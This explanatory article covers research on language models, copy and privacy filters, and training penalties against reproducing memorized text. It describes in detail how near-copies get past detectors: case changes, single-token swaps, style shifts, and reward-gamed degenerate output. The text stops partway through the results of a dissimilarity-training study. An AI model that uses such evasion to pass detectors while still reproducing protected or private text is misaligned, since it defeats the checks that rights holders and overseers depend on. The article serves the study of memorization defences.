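# Do language models trained against copy detectors forget memorized text or learn to evade detection?

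## What does a reproduction detector measure, and what could a model learn from it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large collections of books, news articles, public code and web pages. Much of their output is new, but they can also reproduce parts of that text word for word or nearly so. This can expose private information, and it has led to lawsuits against developers. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and its complaint showed GPT-4 outputs that follow the newspaper's articles for hundreds of words. In one example, reprinted in *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), the model wrote "its yellow cabs" where the newspaper had "its signature yellow cabs", and kept the rest of the sentence.

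Developers have responded with reproduction detectors, which are procedures that score how closely an output matches a known text. Some detectors serve as output filters, which block or change matching output while people use the model. Others supply a training penalty, a score fed back into training to make matching outputs less likely. Most detectors compare only wording. A model trained against one could forget a passage, keep it but stop producing it, or reword it enough to pass. All three give a low score, so telling them apart requires knowing something about how models store text and what each score measures.

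### How a model comes to hold a passage

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step then picks a token and appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats. The simplest sampling rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Other rules add randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different texts.

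The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token of a document from the tokens before it, and an algorithm changes the weights to make the true token more probable. This procedure does not distinguish learning English from learning a particular page of English. A model trained on fairy tales, to take Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, will probably put "time" after "once upon a", having learned this from many stories. The same adjustments can also make each token of a single passage the most probable one to follow the tokens before it, especially if the passage occurs many times in the data. Greedy decoding from the opening words then reproduces the passage.

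Cooper and Grimmelmann separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from it, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation is the appearance of such a copy in an output, whatever the user intended. Extraction is narrower, since it requires a user who prompts the model in order to get the copy. Memorization happens in training and is a property of the weights, while regurgitation and extraction are events that happen when the model generates text. (They also argue that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under US copyright law, which is a separate matter.)

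If a model outputs a long passage, its weights must have held it, but the weights can also hold passages that the model never outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds scans of every page but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because Google Books is a database and a model stores information differently. Researchers mostly have to infer what a model's weights hold from the text they can extract. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* that this necessarily underestimates memorization, since a better extraction method may always exist.

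### Six ways to score a match

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sorts similarity measures into three groups, using a line from *Harry Potter* as an example. The exact match is "Mrs Dursley had a sister called Lily Potter", the near-duplicate is that she "had a sibling named Lily Potter", and the semantically similar version is "Mrs. Dursley's sister went by the name Lily Potter". The common measures range roughly from those that one changed word can defeat to those that are meant to compare meaning.

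Exact substring matching is the strictest detector. It finds the longest unbroken run of characters or words that the output shares with the source, and reports a match if that run is longer than a set threshold.

Next comes n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens:

$$\text{overlap}_n = \frac{\text{n-grams in the output that also occur in the source}}{\text{all n-grams in the output}}$$

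Choosing *n* involves a trade-off, which *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes for a filter that blocks every matching n-gram. If *n* is small, the filter also blocks common phrases, and if *n* is large, it lets memorized sequences through.

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A program finds it by filling in a grid. For the first *i* characters of one text and the first *j* of the other, the distance is

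$$d(i,j) = \min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\; d(i,j-1)+1,\; d(i-1,j-1)+\delta\,\}$$

where δ is 0 if the two current characters agree and 1 if they differ. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a value from 0, for identical texts, to 1. The same count works on whole words.

ROUGE-L rests on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) gives the formula in its recall form:

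$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the source text}}$$

Dividing by the length of the output instead gives precision, and many researchers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) measures the share of outputs whose ROUGE-L F1 exceeds 0.4, after converting the texts to lowercase and cutting them to the first 100 words.

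BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores how close a translation is to one by a professional. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it, the procedure computes the n-gram precision $p_n$ for *n* from 1 to 4, counting each n-gram at most as often as it occurs in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four values and multiplies it by a penalty for short outputs. With *c* for the length of the output and *r* for that of the reference, the usual form is

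$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Papineni (2002) notes in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that an identical text scores 1 and a text that shares no words with the reference scores 0, however fluent it is. He compares the length penalty to a cheating detector. Like the cap on repeated n-grams, the penalty guards against scores that are too high. A copy detector creates the opposite incentive, toward low scores, so the length penalty helps the copier.

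Embedding similarity is the most tolerant of rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token in its context, in such a way that tokens with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced, pairs each token of one text with its most similar token in the other. For source tokens $x_i$ and output tokens $y_j$, with embeddings scaled to length 1,

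$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; x_i\cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\; x_i\cdot y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The BERTScore paper gives the example sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to it than "consumers prefer imported cars", because BLEU counts shared words. BERTScore aims to correct such errors. Wei and colleagues use a coarser variant, with one embedding for each whole text. This approach tolerates rewording, but two reporters who cover the same event independently should also produce articles with similar embeddings, so a high score alone is weak evidence of copying.

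### A 50-word passage, altered four ways

Replacing every tenth word of a 50-word passage with a new one puts a replacement in every run of ten words, so no 10-gram matches the original. But the other 45 words keep their original order, so ROUGE-L recall is 45/50, or 0.9, and a reader would call the result the same passage.

The table also includes three other alterations, which affect the measures differently: swapping the two halves of the passage, giving only the first half, and giving the whole passage unchanged followed by 150 new words. The arithmetic assumes that no word occurs twice in the passage and that no new word occurs in it.

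| Measure | Every tenth word replaced | Halves swapped | First half only | Whole passage plus 150 new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest exact match (words) | 9 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Edit distance (words) | 5 | 50 | 25 | 150 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

So the ranking by tolerance is only rough. Swapping the two halves of a text barely changes BLEU but makes edit distance as high as for an unrelated text of the same length. Padding a perfect copy leaves ROUGE-L recall at 1 but lowers BLEU to a quarter. Each measure has its own easy way to a low score, and training a model against one measure gives no extra reward for alterations that would also lower the others.

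Whether an output counts as memorized also depends on the threshold. Ippolito and colleagues count an output as approximately memorized when its BLEU score against the true continuation exceeds 0.75. They chose that value by inspecting examples, and they caution that it may both overcount and undercount. The passage with every tenth word replaced scores 0.76, so it narrowly counts as memorized. Replacing one more word, in the middle of an unchanged run, lowers the score to 0.71, and the passage no longer counts. Some measures are harder to defeat with scattered changes. *Anchored Decoding* also reports the total length of all copied runs of six words or more, which is 45 words for the passage with only every tenth word replaced.

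### Three places to put the detector

In the simplest arrangement, the model finishes its answer, the detector compares it with a collection of protected texts, and the system withholds a match or has the model try again. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring and describe two weaknesses. If the model gives a memorized passage very high probability, repeated attempts may produce only that passage. And if the detector checks only whether the whole output occurs in the training data, a text that starts as a copy and then diverges will pass.

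A detector can also act on each token during generation. In Ippolito and colleagues' MemFree decoding, the system checks whether the next token would complete an n-gram on a list drawn from the training data. If so, it sets that token's probability to zero and samples another. This guarantees that no listed n-gram appears, but the model continues from the slightly altered text, and its other probabilities for the passage stay in place.

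Neither arrangement changes the weights. Hartmann and colleagues write that such filters prevent only the revelation of memorized information. That can still be enough for a developer if users have no access to the weights and the filter catches the forms in which the model outputs the text.

In training, the detector's score changes the model itself. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model fitted to human ratings. Developers can add a penalty for similarity to this score or use the penalty in its place. Another approach is to directly lower the probability that the model gives the source text. Many unlearning methods do this. They train a finished model further, with the aim of making it behave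 as if it had never seen certain data.

The detector affects training only through its score. Suppose a training run penalizes 10-gram overlap. An output from a model that has forgotten a passage scores 0, and so does a copy of the passage with every tenth word replaced. The penalty therefore doesn't favor forgetting over rewording. Which one the model learns depends on which is easier to reach from its current weights and on what else the training rewards. If the training also rewards fluent and accurate text, lightly rewording a good passage may well be easier than forgetting it.

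### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Removal means that nobody can recover the memorized text from the model any longer, even with longer prompts, many samples from the same prompt, or methods that work on the weights. It can never be shown conclusively because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, a failed attempt may only mean that the method was poor.

Under suppression, the model keeps the text but stops producing it in ordinary use. It answers the usual prompts with a refusal or something unrelated, so the scores look the same as after removal. One successful recovery shows that the model kept the text, as long as the recovery method did not itself supply it. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate this condition with a "model" that simply repeats its prompt, and so can output any article without having memorized it.

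Evasion is the outcome in which the model still produces the memorized content, altered enough to pass the detector. A filter or a penalty can cause this without any intent on the model's part. The sign of evasion is a low similarity score on the measure that the system enforces, together with a high score on a looser measure or a judgment of close similarity by people who read both texts. This gap is close to proof when the rewording is light, such as the 45 words in order. It is much weaker evidence for free paraphrase, because the model could have learned the same facts from other documents, so a comparison with a model that never trained on the text is necessary.

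A fourth possibility is that the model learns to produce degenerate text. Repeated symbols or broken sentences match nothing, so they satisfy any similarity penalty, but tests on unrelated tasks reveal the problem. Wei and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to Llama 2 7B-chat, a small model from 2023 that they had first trained further on news articles. One method, gradient difference, raises the model's error on the articles to be forgotten and lowers it on others. In comparisons of similarity to the source, it did better than a randomly chosen rival 64% of the time, while the untreated model did so 20% of the time. By that measure alone, it would have looked like one of the better methods. But the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 35.3 to 15.8. Guessing among the four options would give about 25, so the model was presumably often failing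 to answer at all.

These outcomes can occur together. For example, a model might refuse one prompt and paraphrase the passage in response to another. Damaged output is weak evidence of whether the passage is still in the weights.

What removal should look like is easier to state with a baseline, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, provide one. Their measure compares models whose training data included a text *x* with models whose data did not:

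$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and *M* is that model's performance on *x*, which they measured as the share of tokens it predicts correctly given the true preceding tokens. They trained 400 models on each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not.

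The subtraction gives common phrases low scores. An all-capitals announcement by the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65 because models predicted it well only if they had trained on it. A stock-options notice written from a template scored 0.04 because models that hadn't trained on it had seen near-copies elsewhere in the data and could predict it almost as well.

A penalized model should match the second term of the formula. Suppose models trained without an article predict 40% of its tokens correctly, and the original model predicted 95%. Removing the memorized text should lower the model's accuracy to about 40%, and no further. If accuracy fell to 5% on that article but stayed normal on similar ones, that would suggest the model is avoiding the right words, which it could hardly do without some trace of what they are.

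Measuring the baseline takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues used models with about 112 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody trains a frontier model hundreds of times to test one article. Hartmann and colleagues describe a version that takes less compute, using one comparison model trained on the same data without the text in question. If a recovery attempt works on the original model and fails on the comparison model, memorization is the likely explanation. A return to baseline accuracy is weaker evidence of forgetting, because accuracy also measures the model's output, and training could lower it to 40% while the passage stays recoverable by other means.

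## What do models do when a filter blocks exact copies?

An output filter doesn't change a model's weights, so the model doesn't forget a passage or learn to evade the filter. Any near-copy that gets through must already have been among the model's likely outputs. Testing a model with a filter therefore shows how much evasion occurs before any training could teach the model to evade.

The most detailed evidence comes from MemFree decoding, which Ippolito and colleagues built in 2022 as a stand-in for the filter in GitHub Copilot. Copilot is a coding assistant whose training data and exact filtering method were not public.

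### MemFree decoding, step by step

MemFree needs a list of forbidden n-grams that a computer can search at every token. Ippolito and colleagues built their list from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text and code. They kept only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text.

They stored the list in a Bloom filter, which records whether an item belongs to a set without storing the item. Several hash functions each convert a 10-gram into a position in a long row of bits, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it computes the same positions again. If any of the bits is 0, the 10-gram is not on the list. If all of them are 1, it probably is, although other entries may have set those bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a listed item, but it sometimes reports one that isn't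 there. For *N* items and a false-positive rate *f*, the number of bits it needs is

$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

At the false-positive rate of about 1% that Ippolito and colleagues accepted, a filter needs just under ten bits per 10-gram. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, while one containing every 10-gram in the Pile would have needed 40.5 gigabytes.

During generation, the system adds the most probable next token to the previous nine and looks up the resulting 10-gram in the Bloom filter. It checks only this 10-gram because it has already checked the earlier ones. If the 10-gram is in the filter, the system rejects the token and tries the next most probable one, until a token passes.

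The checks take almost no time: 10,000 lookups need about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

### What GPT-Neo produced under the filter

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on four models from GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They ranged from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model received the first 50 tokens of a passage from the Pile and generated 50 more by greedy decoding.

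The filter cut the number of test passages that the largest model reproduced verbatim from more than 12,000 to four. Each of those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile and so was not on the filter's list.

Approximate similarity also fell, but much less. Larger models' output was closer to the source when there was no filter, but with the filter the average BLEU score stayed near 0.6 at every size. That is high, given that the 50-word passage with every tenth word replaced scored 0.76. The filter was slightly less effective on Pythia, another model family trained on the Pile.

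The average combines different outcomes. Sometimes the replacement token led the model away from the passage, and the rest of the output was new. In other cases the model returned to the passage at once. One prompt came from an article about condors and lead ammunition. When the model reached the name of the California Department of Fish and Wildlife, the filter rejected "Wildlife" and then "Game". It accepted "Wild", a shorter token, and the model completed the word as "Wildife". In other outputs "French Quarter" became "French quarter", and "claim" became "claims". Such changes may matter in a copyright dispute. In a piece of web-page code, the filter changed the characters just before an email address but left the address intact, so the change did not protect the owner's privacy.

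Ippolito and colleagues call this "cheating" the filter (their quotation marks). The closest matches are weaker evidence of memorization than they look. In a random sample of filtered outputs with BLEU above 0.9, most were repetitive text or lists of numbers. One counted upward from 293, which a model could continue without having memorized anything. Memorization is a far better explanation for another, a row of hexadecimal constants from a program, which the model reproduced with little more than an added letter and a missing space.

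In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the source. The model's first choice was presumably a continuation that differed from the source but that the filter happened to block, and its second choice led back to the passage.

Near-copies also appear without a filter. When Ippolito and colleagues counted every unfiltered output with BLEU above 0.75 as memorized, they found up to twice as many cases as exact matching had. So a verbatim filter would have missed some copies even if it had never changed a token.

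### Why this happens without any learning

The filter's effect on the probabilities is simple. Let *c* be the text so far and *B*(*c*) the set of tokens that would complete a listed 10-gram. The new probability of a permitted token *t* is

$$p'(t \mid c) = \frac{p(t \mid c)}{1 - \sum_{b \in B(c)} p(b \mid c)}$$

and that of a blocked token is zero. The permitted tokens keep their order. Suppose the model gives the memorized token a probability of 0.97. Once the filter removes it, the other tokens share the remaining 0.03, scaled up to 1. The leading candidates are often tokens that fit the same place in the same sentence, such as the word in lower case, a synonym, or the first few letters of the word. After one of these, the context is still the memorized passage with a single slip in it, and the likeliest continuation is often the rest of the passage.

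The check also leaves long gaps. As in the 50-word example, one change in every ten tokens is enough, so a memorized continuation of 50 tokens can pass with five changes, starting at the first token after the prompt. The observed pattern fits this. The filter intervened most often at the first token after the prompt and again about ten tokens later, and most of the 6,000 outputs examined from the largest model needed fewer than five changes. (Passages that the model never memorized need few changes too, so that last figure is not a count of near-copies.)

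The system selects from probabilities that pretraining produced, without rewarding the model for passing the check. Once exact copies are blocked, near-copies hold a large share of the remaining probability. A training penalty on 10-gram overlap would start from the same probabilities, so lightly altered copies would be among the first low-penalty outputs it could reinforce.

### Filters in commercial products

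GitHub introduced Copilot's filter in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it let developers block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot with the filter on. They prompted it with unmodified text that occurs many times in the Pile, and in several cases it continued the text almost word for word. In a common software licence, Copilot wrote "redistribut" for "redistribute", "AS" for "as" and "OR" for "or". Elsewhere it made small errors or changed the spacing. Given GitHub's description, the spacing changes should not have helped the text get past the filter. Ippolito and colleagues suspect that the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

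Selection alone may explain these results. A model reciting a long text sometimes makes mistakes. If the filter blocks the exact recitations, users see only the flawed ones, even if the model makes mistakes no more often than before. Ippolito and colleagues give examples of near-copies that got through the filter, but don't report how often this happened.

Ippolito and colleagues also found that a prompt in an altered surface style could lead Copilot to reproduce memorized code in that style, and the filter failed to recognize it. GPT-3 and PaLM, two general language models of the time, often continued famous speeches, licences and song lyrics in an altered style too. The researchers expect the problem to grow as models improve, because nobody can list every possible style in advance.

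GitHub has since updated the filter. The version announced in August 2023 compares suggestions with an index of all public code on GitHub, and it can show the developer the matching repositories instead of hiding the suggestion (GitHub, 2023). GitHub's 2026 documentation still describes a check of about 150 characters, which hides a suggestion if there is "a match, or a near match". This applies to most Copilot products, but some have no blocking mode and provide references to the matching code instead. The documentation doesn't define a near match. GitHub already promised to catch near matches in 2022, when the licence text got through, so the wording alone is no evidence that the gap has closed. But the 2022 tests used an older model and filter, so they may not describe Copilot today.

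Google's Gemini models have a comparable check, which ends a response with the stop reason "RECITATION". Google Cloud's developer reference page *vertexai.preview.generative models.FinishReason* defines the code to mean that the response "was flagged for unauthorized citations". In *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user quotes a more specific description, which refers to passages "recited" from copyrighted material in the model's training data.

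Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, encountered this check while trying to extract books from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model often returned an empty response with the book's title and the start and end positions of the match. This happened with *Sapiens*, *Twilight* and *The Kite Runner*, among others. The researchers infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that serves the model, to compare outputs against. They also attribute some of Gemini's lower extraction scores to output filters.

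A recitation stop shows that an output matched something, but the matching text may have come from the prompt rather than the model's memory. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas reports getting such stops while using Gemini to translate or modify text from the user's own website, so the prompt had supplied the text. Google's descriptions quoted here don't say how long a match must be to trigger a stop, or how much rewording would avoid one.

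### Defences that replace more than the blocked token

Several later methods also act during generation, and their developers have tested them, and often MemFree too, on measures looser than exact matching. The clearest comparison is in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, which introduces a method called CP-Fuse. It needs two models that have trained on separate sets of protected works. At each token, it combines their probabilities:

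$$\log p(t) = \alpha \log p_1(t) + \beta \log p_2(t) + \gamma$$

The weights α and β change as the text grows, and γ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the text so far is much more probable under the first model than under the second, the method shifts weight to the second. A passage that only one model has memorized therefore becomes less likely as soon as the output begins to follow it. A passage that both models have memorized would remain likely, so the method depends on the models having memorized different passages.

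For the test, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models for 50 passes over small datasets, so that they memorized nearly everything. The table shows results for one half of the data, and each figure is an average over roughly the worst 5% of outputs. JPlag, a plagiarism detector for program code, gives scores from 0 to 1.

| Model | Code: exact match (characters) | Code: JPlag | Abstracts: BLEU | Stories: BLEU |
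|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on these samples, no defence | 1,470 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same with MemFree | 165 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Trained on the other half only | 43 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

On code, MemFree cut the length of exact matches by almost 90% but barely changed the JPlag score. It often avoided exact copying by adding spaces or spelling mistakes, which can break a program without altering its structure. On APPS, a set of programming problems, MemFree lowered the share of correct solutions from 0.43 to 0.32, while CP-Fuse scored 0.47.

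MemFree did much better on prose, where BLEU fell to about 0.2, well below GPT-Neo's average of 0.6. This is probably in part because the outputs were longer and each replacement gave the model another chance to diverge from the passage. MemFree's score was still higher than that of a model never trained on the samples, while CP-Fuse matched that model's score on stories.

The difference supports the explanation given above for near-copies. MemFree takes its replacement from the model that memorized the passage, whereas CP-Fuse brings in a model that did not. TokenSwap, which Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, introduced, follows the same principle with less machinery. It takes the probabilities of common function words such as "the" and "in" from a very small model, which has memorized almost nothing, and leaves all other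 words to the large one. They prove a bound on the probability that a memorized sequence of *l* tokens survives:

$$q \le e^{-\gamma(1-\beta)l}$$

Here γ is the share of tokens that are function words, and β is the average share of the function words' total probability held by the most likely one. For example, if γ is 0.25 and β is 0.6, the bound for 100 tokens is about 1 in 22,000. The bound covers only exact reproduction, so looser copying has to be measured by experiment. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model that had memorized short stories, exact copies fell from 83% of outputs to 0.1%, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.89 to 0.19. On mathematical abstracts, ROUGE-L fell only from 0.98 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 for CP-Fuse, so more of the original wording survived.

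*Anchored Decoding* applies the idea to much larger models. It pairs a "risky" model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, with a "safe" one that has trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The next token comes from a weighted mixture of the two:

$$p^*(t) \propto p_{\text{safe}}(t)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\; p_{\text{risky}}(t)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

When λ is 0, the risky model generates the text alone. The system raises λ just enough to keep the mixture within a set distance of the safe model. If the prompt looks memorized, the system allows less distance at the start, where most copying begins.

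The researchers tested this on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels with six measures of copying, covering exact runs of text, shared words and near-duplicates. They scaled each measure so that the risky model scores 0% and the safe model, whose overlap occurs by chance, scores 100%. Anchored Decoding passed 75% with all six pairs of models, and MemFree passed it with only one. The comparison puts MemFree at some disadvantage, because its blocklist came from a single passage retrieved for each prompt, and a poor retrieval would have left it little to block.

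*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, which rewrites a model's finished answer. It uses a Bloom filter to find quotations from protected text, then gives the answer and the list of quotations to a second model with instructions to reword them. It repeats this until no quotation exceeds a set length, and it can refuse to answer if that fails. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained further on news articles. About 20% of the model's unfiltered answers contained a quotation longer than 100 characters, compared with at most 0.1% after BloomScrub. BloomScrub also raised the edit distance from the source much more than MemFree, which raised it only marginally.

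BloomScrub deliberately rewords memorized text until a detector no longer finds a match, which MemFree's near-copies do by accident. It changes the wording more than MemFree does, but is meant to preserve the information. On questions about *New York Times* articles, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 47.8% against 47.9%. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage, since US copyright law generally does not protect facts. Preserving the information would not help if the memorized text were private, such as someone's medical history. They acknowledge that their guarantee covers only long verbatim quotations, and that a comparable guarantee against non-literal copying remains an open problem.

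## What does a model learn when similarity to the source is penalized in training?

A training penalty changes which texts a model is likely to produce, while an output filter can only choose among texts that are already likely. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (Kassem, 2023) reports the most direct experiment on the question. It trained GPT-Neo models to continue passages from the Pile in words that differ from the original, with the aim that they would paraphrase what they had memorized. In one of the paper's examples, the training text is "Alice green lives at 187 bob street", and the trained model should end the sentence with "12 red street" instead.

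The three models had 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The passages came from a benchmark of 15,000 Pile excerpts designed to be easy to extract, including news, code, log files and copyright notices. The model received the third block of 50 tokens from each 200-token excerpt and wrote the next 50, which a detector compared with the original text. Kassem trained on 13,500 excerpts and kept 1,500 for testing.

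### How the training works

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. Each continuation's reward was its score from the detector, and a small added network predicted that reward. The advantage, *A*, is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. Training makes a continuation more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

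PPO also limits how much one batch can change the model. Let ρ be the probability of an output under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The update maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Kassem sets ε to 0.2, so clipping removes any gain from making a good output more than 20% more probable in one update. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes the same clipping in GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several outputs for one prompt instead of predicting the reward.

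Over the whole run, a different term holds the model near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, here the original GPT-Neo. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) states the full objective for a prompt *x*, an output *y* and a reward *r* as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

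Kassem set β to 0.2 and applied the penalty to every token. If the trained model gives a token ten times the probability that the original model gave it, the penalty for that token is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. The penalty was meant to stop the model from earning its reward with output such as blank space.

Kassem compared three rewards. Negative SacreBLEU is 100 minus the score on SacreBLEU, a standardized version of BLEU. The second reward combines this with a fluency term, taking half of negative SacreBLEU and subtracting half of the output's perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model:

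$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The third reward is negative BERTScore.

None of these rewards requires a faithful paraphrase. SacreBLEU counts shared n-grams and does not measure meaning, although Kassem describes it as based on semantic similarity. BERTScore is designed to compare meaning, so rewarding a low BERTScore encourages the model to change the meaning as well as the wording. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rephrase web pages for use as training data, instead rewards a high BERTScore to preserve their meaning. The rephrased pages had an average BERTScore of 0.75 with that reward and 0.56 without it.

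### What the models changed first

Kassem found that at the start of training, the models wrote the same continuation in all capitals or all lower case. Then they changed individual words or numbers, later several words at once, and eventually they rephrased whole phrases or substituted similar ones. With too much training, the output drifted from the meaning of the true text, and some of it was just question marks or a single repeated word. Kassem gives no counts for these stages and doesn't say whether they were the same under all three rewards.

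The middle of the sequence occurs because BLEU, unlike 10-gram overlap, tends to fall further with each change. In another of Kassem's examples, which contains a name, an address and a phone number, replacing one word of the address leaves a SacreBLEU score of 84.92. The model's reward for that change would be about 15 out of 100, and further changes can raise it.

The first stage is harder to explain. If the detector treats "the" and "THE" as different words, a copy in capitals gets nearly the full reward, so training does little to encourage any other change. But Kassem writes that changing the case did not reduce similarity, which suggests that the comparison ignored case, although the paper doesn't state this.

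The table illustrates the difference with an invented example, in which the true continuation is "the archive moved to Harbour Street in 1962 after a flood ruined the basement of the town hall". The paraphrase is "when a flood ruined the town hall's cellar, the archive moved to new premises on Harbour Street in 1962", and the unrelated text shares no words with the original. The rewards are 100 minus BLEU, counting words only.

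| Invented output | Reward if case counts | Reward if case is ignored | Keeps the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Copy in capitals | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Unrelated text | 100 | 100 | No |

Ignoring case closes one loophole. The paraphrase still earns more than half of the reward while giving away everything in the source.

### How much similarity fell

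Kassem judged that negative BERTScore best balanced dissimilarity and fluency. The table shows its results on the test passages, converted to ordinary SacreBLEU, where 100 is an exact copy. The longer prompt adds the 100 tokens that came before the usual 50.

| Model and prompt | SacreBLEU before | SacreBLEU after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 50 tokens | 40.4 | 32.3 | 3.85 | 4.01 |
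| 125M, 150 tokens | 54.3 | 45.0 | 4.12 | 4.15 |
| 1.3B, 50 tokens | 65.8 | 46.8 | 2.18 | 2.64 |
| 1.3B, 150 tokens | 90.9 | 63.8 | 1.55 | 1.71 |
| 2.7B, 50 tokens | 72.8 | 38.2 | 1.92 | 4.46 |
| 2.7B, 150 tokens | 89.4 | 55.4 | 1.41 | 1.82 |

Kassem also counted the outputs that scored above 75%, Ippolito and colleagues' threshold for approximate memorization. With the short prompt, the count fell from 910 to 497 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 1,036 to 321 for the largest model. If these counts cover all 1,500 test passages, the largest model still came close to copying about one in five.

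The training had penalized the models on other excerpts, not on these. It gave them no information about which words in the test passages to forget. So the models probably learned a general habit of departing from the continuation they would otherwise have written, which works on any memorized passage. (Standard licence texts may occur in both sets, in which case some test passages were not really new.)

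The results with the longer prompt are also evidence against removal. It raised the trained 2.7-billion-parameter model's SacreBLEU from 38 to 55, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model's from 47 to 64. If the passages were gone, more context should have helped only as much as it helps a model that never saw them. Kassem had no such model for comparison, and some of the increase may come from boilerplate that anyone could guess with enough context. Kassem interprets the results as a sign of robustness, because the models without this training scored about 90 with the same prompt. The paper doesn't test other ways of recovering the text.

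The rise in perplexity from 1.92 to 4.46 is not clear evidence of damage either. Kassem measured it with the original model, for which memorized text is extremely predictable. A fluent paraphrase also raises perplexity, while one word repeated fifty times may barely raise it. Including perplexity in the reward did not reliably keep it down. For the largest model, perplexity was 8.6 with the fluency term and 6.1 with negative SacreBLEU alone. Dissimilarity was also nine points higher with the term, which at equal weights easily outweighs the extra perplexity in the reward.

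The sample outputs in Kassem's appendix are more informative than the averages:

- For a common software licence, the output kept nearly all of the warranty disclaimer and changed the end. Its dissimilarity score was 30.
- For a disclaimer on a small-business website, it copied about the first 19 words and then continued with a different disclaimer, for a score of 53.
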